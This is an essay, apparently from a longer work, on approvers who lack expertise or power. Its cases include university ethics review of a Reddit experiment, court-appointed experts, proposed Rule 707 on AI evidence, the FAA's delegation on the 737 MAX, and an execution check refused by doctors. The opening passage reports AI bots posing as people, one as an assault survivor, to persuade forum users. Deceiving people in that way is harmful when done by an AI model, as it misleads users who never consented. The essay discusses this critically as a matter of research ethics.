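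The committee could foresee this without understanding language models. Two of its three points, on informing participants and obeying the rules, identified what later caused the outrage. In a well-known precedent, Facebook had faced similar criticism in 2014 for secretly altering thousands of users' news feeds to see how it affected their moods. The committee may have been told only that AI agents would join a forum, not that one would pose as an assault survivor. But its main limitation was that it had no power to enforce its recommendations.

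Its advice to inform participants "as much as possible" could also be read as allowing researchers to tell them almost nothing, because telling people that they are arguing with a bot could spoil an experiment on whether bots persuade them. A firmer condition would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission first, or to drop the study if they could not inform participants.

An American board with authority over the study could have made such a condition binding, though giving the Zurich committee the same power would not have improved its judgement. The Common Rule exempts some harmless behavioural experiments from full review, but only if participants agree in advance to take part and to any deception involved. A board can also send someone to observe the research. It might still have approved the experiment, because the rules allow boards to waive consent in some circumstances.

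The university at first stood by its approval of the study, although the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It could thus cite the review to defend the study while maintaining that the researchers had been free to disregard the committee's advice. Reddit said it was making formal legal demands of the researchers. The university also said that future research of this kind would involve coordinating with online communities before experiments on their platforms. Moderators know their forum's rules and members better than a faculty committee does and could have objected before the first bot posted, but consulting them would not make the committee's advice binding.

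## Technical advisers to judges

Unlike the Zurich committee, which foresaw what was wrong with the experiment but could not stop it, American trial judges have the power to keep out scientific evidence but may not know whether they should. Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993, a federal judge must find an expert's methods reliable before a jury may rely on them. Many states have similar rules. The party offering the evidence is in effect applying for the judge's approval. The judge has one advantage over a magistrate reading a warrant application, because the other side is present and can bring its own experts.

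### How well judges understand the science

In *Daubert*, two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. Until then, many courts had asked only whether scientists in the relevant field generally accepted a method. The Supreme Court told judges to examine the method themselves. They should consider whether it can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field accepts it. Koehler (2018) calls this guidance "sensible, but vague", and asks how a trial judge can know whether an error rate is low enough or a laboratory's controls can be trusted.

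Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, had the same worry at the time. The majority had linked testing to falsifiability, the idea that it must be possible to prove a scientific theory wrong. Rehnquist wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by this and suspected that some federal judges would be too. He did not think the law required them to become amateur scientists.

In 2001 Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 state judges that largely bore him out. Most of the judges supported the screening role, and most could explain peer review and general acceptance. But only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates. The judges answered an interviewer's questions without the briefs and testimony that would explain such terms in a real case, so they may do better in court.

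Studies of published opinions suggest that courts examined expert evidence more closely after *Daubert* but still relied mainly on general acceptance. That is the easiest of the five considerations for a judge to apply, because a judge can find out what scientists think without assessing their reasons. Koehler sees nothing wrong with this kind of deference, since the questions are scientific, and recommends that judges look to the broader scientific community. The community has to be broad because the people who practise a forensic method nearly always accept it.

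A judge can expose a bad method with a simple question. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) quotes a judge who asked an expert witness for his error rate. "Zero," the witness replied, because in every case in which he had testified, "the guy's been convicted". To see the flaw, the judge only had to know that a conviction is not an independent check on the evidence that helped to produce it. Even if the witness had said that examiners made no mistakes in 100 tests, that would not have shown that their error rate was zero. An examiner who is wrong 3% of the time would get through 100 tests without a mistake about once in twenty attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The judge would also need to ask whether the test samples were as difficult as the one in the case.

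Training seems to help, though the evidence is weak. In a survey summarised by CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, judges with more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and reported excluding more evidence. But sceptical judges may seek out more training, and excluding more evidence is an improvement only if the evidence was bad. On average, the judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and some forensic practitioners did.

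### Three kinds of help

A federal judge who needs more than training can bring in an expert in one of three roles. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge can appoint an expert witness, who reports findings to the parties and can be called to testify. Either side may question this witness under oath before the trial and cross-examine them during it. A technical adviser teaches the judge in private and gives no evidence. A special master, appointed under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, does part of the court's work, such as reviewing a company's accounts, and then recommends findings.

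| | Rule 706 expert | Technical adviser | Special master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the expert | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | The judge | The judge, after hearing the parties |
| Who hears the advice | The judge, the parties and any jury | Usually the judge alone | The judge and the parties, in a report |
| Who can challenge it | Either party, by cross-examination | Nobody, unless the judge discloses it | Either party, by objecting to the report |

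The roles overlap in practice, and some judges prefer to appoint an expert under Rule 706 even for work that a master could do, because the expert can then testify.

The best-known technical adviser was Arthur Meade, an economist at the University of Rhode Island. In *Reilly v. United States*, a federal judge sitting without a jury had to calculate the lost earnings of a girl who had been negligently injured at birth and would never be able to work. The judge, Pettine (1988), admitted that he was untrained in economics and unable to scrutinise the variables that the parties' experts argued over. He obtained permission to spend up to $1,000 on a consultant and telephoned professors at nearby universities. The first had already spoken to the girl's lawyer and recognised the case from Pettine's description, and Pettine ended the call after getting some other names. A second economist didn't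 want to be involved in litigation. Meade was the third, and he accepted.

Pettine described such an adviser as a "specialized law clerk" with up to five functions. The adviser translates technical language, sets out where the parties disagree, relates the disagreement to the general principles of the field, gives an opinion on the technical facts, and may carry out experiments. The first three functions help a judge follow the evidence, but the opinion and experiments can introduce new material that the parties may never see. The government, as defendant, asked for a new trial partly because of the appointment. Pettine refused, writing that the government had confused an adviser with a Rule 706 witness.

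### Why judges seldom appoint experts

*Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) examines why judges so rarely used Rule 706. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal district judges. Of the 431 who replied, 86 (20%) had appointed an expert at least once. Cecil and Willging estimated that these judges had made 225 appointments during their time on the bench, or about one for every two judges who replied. A search of published cases had found only 47 that involved an appointment or discussed one at length, because many of the other cases with appointments had settled or had caused no dispute.

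The researchers also interviewed 68 of the 86 judges about what the experts had done. Doctors were the most common experts, appointed in 24 cases, often because the two sides' own doctors completely disagreed about what proper treatment would have been. Engineers were appointed in 15 cases, most of them about patents or trade secrets. With the parties' agreement, they usually explained the technology to a judge sitting without a jury, so they were in effect technical advisers. Accountants were appointed in 12 cases. Other judges had appointed a geologist to assess the risk of earthquakes and a theologian to testify about whether "secular humanism" had a basis in religion.

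Of the judges who answered the question, 87% thought court-appointed experts were likely to help in at least some cases. But judges avoided appointing them because they regarded an appointment as an extraordinary step, for the rare case in which the parties' own experts had left the judge unable to make an informed decision. They trusted the adversarial system to work in other cases.

Judges also faced practical obstacles. They often did not realise they needed help until just before the trial, when there was little time to find anyone. The parties rarely suggested an appointment, presumably because each already had an expert and a neutral one might favour the other side. In civil cases the parties normally share the cost of an appointment, which is difficult if one of them is poor. Some judges did not know the procedure existed.

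About half of the 86 judges had appointed an expert more than once, which suggests that they found the first appointment worthwhile. Those who made only one may not have had another suitable case. One judge had used experts more than twenty times, as a routine step in asbestos cases where the two sides' doctors gave opposite diagnoses. Because the conflicting diagnoses prompted the appointment, this judge did not risk noticing too late that an expert was needed.

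The survey took place in 1988, before *Daubert* required judges to screen expert evidence, so it cannot show how they behaved afterwards. But the new duty did not make court-appointed experts routine. In a separate opinion in *General Electric v. Joiner* in 1997, Justice Stephen Breyer was still encouraging trial judges to use such experts and special masters.

### The breast-implant panel

The most ambitious use of Rule 706 began in 1996, when Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama appointed a national panel of four scientists: an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. Thousands of women had sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that silicone had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, such as lupus, and Pointer was handling the federal cases before trial. He asked the panel to review the research on whether implants caused or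 worsened such diseases, and to say how far other scientists could reasonably dispute the views of the experts on either side. The panel did not have to decide whether any particular woman's implants had made her ill.

The panel took more than two years, and in late 1998 it reported that the research did not show a link between implants and these diseases. The lawyers could question its members, and Pointer had their testimony recorded on video so that other courts could use it without calling the members again. One panel could then serve judges across the country, few of whom could have recruited four such specialists for a single trial.

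After the report, claims about these diseases became much harder to win. An independent review by the Institute of Medicine, which reached much the same conclusion in 1999, also contributed. The report came late. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had gone bankrupt in 1995, and juries had already awarded some women millions of dollars.

Judge Robert Jones of Oregon had obtained help faster. In 1996 he appointed four technical advisers for his own implant cases, and they questioned the parties' experts at a hearing that summer. The advisers reported in writing, and the parties could question them. That December Jones ruled that the plaintiffs' evidence on these diseases was inadmissible, but he delayed the ruling's effect until the national panel had reported. His advisers had taken months to reach a conclusion that the larger panel later supported. Their method shows that a technical adviser's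 advice does not have to be private.

### Whether the adviser becomes the judge

Pettine's critics feared that an expert whom the judge trusts will decide the case. He answered that a judge may accept or disregard an adviser's view, so "it is always the court, and never the advisor" who determines the result. This is correct as a statement of legal authority. But a judge who cannot scrutinise the economics, as Pettine said he could not, may have no good reason to disregard an economist.

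Cecil and Willging found that the evidence of court-appointed experts strongly influenced the outcome of cases. That could mean that the experts were usually right, or that judges and juries deferred to them because they were neutral. An expert who favours neither party can still be wrong, or belong to one side of a scientific dispute. The way judges found experts did not rule this out. Judges reported little difficulty in recruiting them, largely because they used their own personal and professional contacts, and the parties typically had no part in nominating anyone.

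Judges also often spoke to their appointed experts without the parties present, usually with the parties' consent. This lets a judge ask basic questions without embarrassment, but it also means nobody can correct the expert's answers, as nobody could correct the NSA's account of its alert list.

The federal appeals court that reviewed *Reilly* later in 1988 upheld Pettine's power to appoint an adviser, but said that suitable cases would be "hen's-teeth rare". It held that an adviser may help a judge think through the evidence but may not add to it, which leaves little room for the experiments on Pettine's list. For future cases it recommended that judges do the following:

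- tell the parties who the adviser will be before making the appointment;
- let them object on grounds such as bias or inexperience;
- put the adviser's duties in writing or on the record;
- have the adviser swear at the end to having kept to those duties.

These safeguards would have revealed the first economist's connection with the case even if he had not mentioned it. But they would not reveal a mistake in what the adviser told the judge, because the parties still would not hear it. Judge Wallace Tashima, dissenting in 2000 in a case about a test for Californian teachers, argued that the judge should also disclose the nature and content of the advice, perhaps in a report. The parties could then answer it, as they could in Oregon. Disclosure takes time and may make an adviser more guarded, but it seems worthwhile when the judge cannot check the advice alone.

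### Engineers as judges

Germany's Federal Patent Court needs advisers less because some of its judges are scientists and engineers. When someone asks the court to cancel a patent, two legal judges and three technical judges hear the case. The technical judges have a degree in science or a technical subject, professional experience and some knowledge of patent law, and many used to be patent examiners. They are full members of the court and have the same vote as the legal judges.

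Appointing engineers as judges removes the objection about who really decides, since the people with the expertise also have the authority. It also avoids the problem of asking for help too late. But a party cannot cross-examine a judge, so an engineer's outdated belief about a technology could influence the result unchallenged. The law partly addresses this by requiring the court to tell the parties early which points it expects to matter most, so that they can respond before the hearing. A technical judge also knows only some fields, so the court divides its work by technology. This is practical for patents, which arrive in large numbers and already sorted by subject, but a district court that sees one dispute over earthquakes in ten years could not justify appointing a geologist as a judge.

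There is little direct evidence that technical judges decide better than judges with only legal training. In the early 2010s Germany's Federal Patent Court, which has technical judges, wholly or partly cancelled well over half of the patents on which it ruled. We can infer little about accuracy from that rate, because people mostly pay to challenge patents that look weak. Other German courts hear infringement cases, and their judges have only legal training but can appoint outside experts. Comparing their decisions with the Patent Court's would not settle the matter either, because the courts decide different questions.

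### Evidence from AI and proposed Rule 707

A party may present the output of an AI system without any expert whom the other side could question. For example, a witness might report a match from a facial-recognition program without knowing how the program works. Rule 702, the federal standard for expert testimony, applies when an expert relies on such a program. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule does not clearly apply when a party presents the output by itself or through an ordinary witness. To close this gap, the committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, proposed a new Rule 707 that would hold the output to the same standard as expert testimony.

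Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Some commentators thought there was no problem yet to solve. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated", which the first draft used, was too broad. Others feared that a rule on AI evidence offered without experts would encourage people to offer it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

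In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not recommend adopting it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and requires the party offering the output to warn the other side. That party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. The judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances.

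A draft note to the rule suggests that the judge consider whether the system's training data represented the population in the case, whether its makers had validated it in similar conditions, and whether anyone independent of them had evaluated it. The other side should also have received enough information about how the system works. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually keep the evidence out, but could admit it if an expert shows how the developers trained the system and that it seldom makes mistakes.

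Under this draft, the party offering the evidence would be at a disadvantage when the judge lacks technical competence, because the judge would normally exclude evidence that the party cannot explain or validate. That resembles Owsley's approach to the stingray applications. However, the draft does not give the judge anyone to help assess the explanation. A judge who has trouble with error rates will also have trouble with a validation study, whether a person or a program made the errors. An opposing expert could help, but if a defendant cannot afford one, the judge might have good reason to appoint an expert under Rule 706.

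Judges will not apply the rule soon, if ever. When the committee delayed it in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee wanted to hear from technology experts first, and planned an October symposium on whether the country needed the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes, AI-made fake recordings or images, for which it has a separate draft rule (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Until some rule passes, a party may be able to avoid the test for expert evidence by offering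 an AI system's output without an expert.

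## Letting the applicant approve itself: the Boeing 737 MAX

A judge who doesn't understand a technology can appoint an expert. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, and it relies largely on experts employed by the manufacturer, whom it authorises to approve the company's work on its behalf. Google also did part of an approver's job when it made a detective narrow a request for data, but Google was not the one seeking approval.

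The argument for delegation is that a manufacturer's engineers know its design better than outsiders can, and that the FAA cannot hire enough people to match them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, while Boeing's unit of delegates had about 1,500 people. The FAA has delegated some certification work for more than fifty years, and most other countries' authorities do the same.

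### How the delegation works

The present system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. The FAA authorises a company, which chooses and manages the employees who will act as the agency's delegates. The company must show that its aircraft meets each safety requirement, and either the FAA or a delegate must confirm this. The FAA is supposed to review the delegates' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, before it certifies the design. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and handle anything new or critical to safety itself.

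Under the older system, the FAA appointed delegates individually, and each dealt regularly with someone at the agency. Under ODA, a Boeing delegate with a problem first had to try to solve it inside the company. Delegates could contact FAA engineers directly only on narrow technical questions, and then had to give the company a summary of the conversation. This spared the FAA's few engineers many inquiries but made them less likely to hear a delegate's worries.

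### What MCAS was for, and how it changed

The 737 MAX was an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, in a different position on the wing, changed how it handled in some tight, high-speed turns. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the control column would feel as the rules required. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

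MCAS activated based on readings from a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed, close to a stall. On 30 March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by about 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with about 0.6 in the earlier design. A report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, found that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

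One of the two managers was Michael Teal, the project's chief engineer. He later told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had trusted the engineers who advised him. The competence gap therefore existed at Boeing as well as the FAA.

Boeing's safety case also assumed, based on FAA guidance for test flights, that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. In ten seconds the redesigned system could complete its whole 2.5-degree movement. In a simulator in 2012, before the redesign, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic".

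The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's figures. Unlike test pilots, airline pilots do not know which fault is coming, and a NASA study had found that they took much longer to respond even when they expected a problem.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS early on, but described it as a change to the existing "speed trim" system that would seldom activate. Its employees had agreed in 2013 to describe it this way to outsiders because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". One of the delegates meant to represent the FAA approved the plan. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if pilots of the previous 737 needed simulator training. By early 2017 Southwest had 200 on firm order.

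Within hours of the redesign's approval in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. It told the agency that the system "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed, but the officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that the FAA's test pilots knew about the change. Courthouse News, a legal news service, reports that the engineers responsible for certification were not told.

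| Group | Its task | Knew of the redesign before certification? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA flight-test staff | Testing how the aircraft flew | Yes |
| FAA certification engineers | Judging whether the design was safe | No |
| FAA officials dealing with the manual | Deciding whether pilots needed to read about MCAS | No |
| Some Boeing delegates | Checking the design on the FAA's behalf | Yes |

Boeing did not submit documents about the increase in MCAS's power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Meanwhile, the FAA was handing more of the review to Boeing. A history of the certification by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020), cited in the House committee's report, records that Boeing's delegates were responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November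 2016. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated them. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It pointed out in a September 2020 letter to the committee that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system, by name, and had called it new. That rebuts a charge of total concealment, but not the complaint that the FAA's certification engineers and the officials dealing with the manual worked from an outdated description.

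### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia flew with a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. Afterwards the captain reported several warnings but did not mention cutting the power. The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than twenty times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

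On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement. The order did not mention MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines three days later. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died.

### Three explanations

The committee puts much of the blame on excessive delegation, and good evidence supports this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, it would probably have made Boeing change the design. Four delegates knew about the 2012 simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. Another delegate knew in 2017 that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft, and accepted Boeing's plan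 to leave it unrepaired until 2020.

Delegates depended on the applicant for pay and promotion, a conflict of interest that also arises when AI developers test their own models. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Yet in December 2015 one delegate asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause MCAS to act wrongly. After a test flight in June 2016, the same engineer raised concerns about MCAS working against the pilot. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the engineer did not report them to the FAA. Boeing later said its experts and pilots had judged that crews could handle repeated activation with familiar techniques. The usual argument for delegation was therefore partly right, because Boeing's staff had the expertise to find the fault, but they lacked independence and an easy way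 to reach the FAA. Delegation also does not explain why FAA officials approved the change to the manual, since they made that decision themselves.

A shortage of expertise at the FAA could explain why it did not supervise the delegates better. Its Boeing office assigned two technical staff to each of the company's aircraft programmes, and some were new engineers. Only six of its 24 engineers were senior. The panel thought these engineers might have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had been so little involved. If so, delegation made the shortage worse, since engineers who no longer review designs have fewer chances to learn to question them. In February 2017 unions representing FAA staff warned that the agency was relying too much on audits after certification, which were unlikely to catch unsafe features.

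But the panel wrote only that the shortage "may have" contributed, and more experts would not have been enough. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several documents and sent the FAA only a summary of its hazard analysis. According to the House committee's report, a draft FAA review after the first crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment. An experienced engineer might have demanded a better document, but might also have been overruled. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on the Boeing 787.

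The facts best fit a failure to send the redesign back for a fresh review. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover low-speed MCAS, so the FAA kept its earlier, relaxed view of the system even though it had become more powerful. The panel believed a fully informed FAA would probably have required a special analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column.

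Even so, a new review might have passed the redesign if the reviewers had accepted the four-second assumption, which came from the agency's own guidance. The decision to rely on one sensor also came before the redesign. A useful review would have had to re-examine these earlier decisions as well as the new numbers.

The official process did not require this. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in February 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee also stressed that the FAA had followed its process, and argued in a statement carried by the trade publication AJOT that the FAA and Boeing needed to re-evaluate their assumptions. The FAA's draft review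 likewise found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Its acting head, Dan Elwell, had conceded to Congress in 2019 that MCAS seemed to be a safety-critical system.

### Where delegation has a good record

Flying has been very safe even with extensive delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. American airlines had only one passenger death in more than ten years, which Elwell put at one death in 90 million flights. Over much of that period, manufacturers did most of the certification work. In 2018, four American companies approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited by the inspector general. These figures make it hard to argue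 that delegating a high share of the work is dangerous in itself.

These figures are weaker evidence that delegation makes flying safe. Pilots, mechanics and air-traffic controllers also prevent crashes, and many of the aircraft in use were older designs with years of service. The American figure also excludes the two MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

The failures suggest that delegation is risky when a feature is new and the agency relies on an incomplete safety assessment, as happened with both MCAS and the 787's lithium batteries. In 2013 regulators grounded the 787, which Boeing had also developed under ODA, after the batteries caught fire. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission.

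Delegation therefore seems safest for familiar designs with a long service record. The panel thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is adequately involved. To be involved enough, the agency needs engineers who can challenge the delegates' work, delegates who can report problems without fear for their jobs, and a rule that a significant change reopens the earlier approval.

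### Reform and the return of some authority

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about design changes that materially alter the safety information they have already submitted. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA must also approve each new delegate, and company supervisors may not interfere with the delegates' work. These provisions address most of what went wrong with MCAS, provided the applicant recognises a change as significant and reports it.

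The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that, during the retesting, Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The FAA also took back some of Boeing's authority. In 2019 it began issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. This certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA's signature at this stage would not have prevented the MCAS crashes, because the fault was in the approved design.

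The FAA had been doing the final sign-off for more than four years, but this did not prevent the next serious accident. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and had not replaced the four bolts that held it in place, and Boeing had no record of the removal. FAA inspectors could not see that the bolts were missing because the cabin wall hid that area. The inspector general later found weaknesses in how the agency oversaw production of the 737 and 787, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth).

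In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. One allegation was that an employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a MAX that the delegate believed did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, in alternate weeks with the agency, so that FAA inspectors could spend more time watching the aircraft being built. That is a reasonable exchange if they do, because an inspector on the factory floor is more likely to notice missing bolts than one who signs the final certificate.

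The FAA has been slower to revise its rules on design changes. In June 2026 the inspector general still listed two of the 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One was to update the rule under which manufacturers add new technology to old designs. The other was to improve the procedures of the FAA group that assesses pilot training, including by documenting its approvals.

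## When the approver refuses, stays silent or steps aside

Boeing's delegates had the expertise that the FAA lacked, and most of them signed off. In February 2006, hours before California was due to execute Michael Morales, two anaesthesiologists refused to carry out a court-ordered check that they had the expertise to perform.

A jury had sentenced Morales to death for the rape and murder of Terri Winchell. California planned to give him a sedative to make him unconscious, a second drug to paralyse him and a third to stop his heart. Both sides agreed that it would be unconstitutional to give the last two drugs to someone who was awake. Morales argued that the prison's way of giving the sedative might not work.

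### A check that needed a doctor

Judge Jeremy Fogel explained his reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Conditionally Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2006). The state's medical expert said that the dose of sedative would make practically anyone unconscious within a minute. But according to the prison's own logs, six prisoners had apparently kept breathing for longer than that. In the most recent execution, a month earlier, breathing had apparently continued for nine minutes. The expert replied that witnesses might have seen chest wall movements rather than breathing, which Fogel accepted was possible, but he would not disregard the logs. Once the second drug had paralysed a prisoner, only someone trained in anaesthesia could tell whether he was awake.

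Fogel let the state choose between using sedatives alone and having someone with formal training in anaesthesia verify that Morales was unconscious before the other drugs went in. If the state did neither, the order would automatically postpone the execution until after a full hearing. Fogel thought either option would protect Morales from extreme pain without making the state wait for a trial that could only change how it executed him.

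The state first proposed that the prison warden do the checking, according to Human Rights Watch. Asked whether the warden was qualified, a spokesman for California's attorney general said he was, to "a lay-person standard". Fogel rejected the proposal, and the state then found the two anaesthesiologists.

The doctors had agreed to do less than the court expected. Fogel (2006), in *Morales v. Tilton*, found that prison officials had apparently told the doctors they would only observe, while the state's lawyers had told the court that the doctors would make sure Morales stayed unconscious. An appeals court upheld the order on the understanding that the doctors could take "all medically appropriate steps" if he woke. The doctors received a copy of that ruling three or four hours before the scheduled execution and almost immediately said they could not proceed.

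The anesthesiologists objected that they might have to step in if Morales woke or showed pain, which "would clearly be medically unethical", according to their statement quoted in California Healthline's *Anesthesiologist Decline to Supervise Execution After Criticism*. Under their profession's stricter ethical guidance, as American Medical News (2006) describes it, doctors should not even monitor vital signs at an execution, though they may certify a death that someone else has already determined. State law did not forbid doctors to take part.

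The doctors objected on principle, so they would still have refused after a clearer explanation of the task, but several days earlier, while the state still had time to prepare for the sedative-only option. As it was, officials asked for that option in the middle of the night, and Fogel had almost no evidence of how they would carry it out. He therefore required a person licensed to give intravenous drugs to inject the sedative directly, inside the execution chamber. The state could not or would not meet this condition, and the postponement took effect.

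### Replace, lower, stop or redesign

When a competent approver withdraws, the applicant can look for a replacement, ask for a lower requirement, change the procedure so that it needs less expert checking, or stop. California had tried to lower the requirement by proposing the warden, and it had no replacement ready for the doctors. The sedative-only plan changed the procedure. Fogel later wrote that the more reliable and transparent the method of giving the anaesthetic, the less need for anyone with medical training. He also said that the Constitution does not necessarily require a medical professional at an execution.

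The halt gave the court time to find out how executions worked. Fogel visited the prison in March and heard four days of evidence in September. A nurse who had prepared the sedative for many executions testified that "we don't have training, really". The team injected the drugs from a crowded room next to a converted gas chamber, where the light was too dim and the door too well sealed for them to tell whether a prisoner was conscious. One of the two anaesthesiologists, testifying as the state's main medical expert, said a man executed in 2001 might well have been awake when he received the drug that stopped his heart. In December Fogel concluded that California's system "is broken, but it can be fixed".

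California has executed nobody since January 2006. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California* traces the long halt to the Morales case. A state appeals court struck down a revised lethal injection procedure in 2008 because officials had skipped the required public notice and comment, according to Prison Legal News' *California's Lethal Injection Protocol Invalidated for Failure to Comply with APA*. Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium on executions in 2019.

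The doctors' refusal explains only part of the delay. They blocked the execution for one night, though a supporter of the death penalty could still complain that two doctors had blocked a punishment that California's voters and legislators had repeatedly endorsed. After that, the state's own poor practice and its failure to follow its rule-making procedure did more to prolong the delay. In 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's similar three-drug method, so the combination of drugs was not in itself unlawful.

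### Appealing, or asking another judge

An applicant who thinks a refusal is wrong can also challenge it or take the request elsewhere. Federal prosecutors did both in 2014, after John Facciola, a magistrate judge in Washington, D.C., refused their requests.

The first refusal, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In the Matter of the Search of Information* (2014), concerned an Apple email account in a kickback investigation. The application followed a Justice Department template. Apple would hand over everything in the account from December 2013 onwards, and agents would then "seize" only what was relevant. Magistrate Judge Facciola held that the government seizes data as soon as it receives it, so it needed probable cause for everything Apple handed over. The application was also drafted so carelessly that, read strictly, it never asked Apple for any emails.

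Facciola had first tried partial approval, signing earlier warrants with an extra order to return or destroy irrelevant data. In November 2013 he had warned that he would stop signing unless prosecutors narrowed their requests. He suggested that Apple search the account itself, or that a special master oversee the search.

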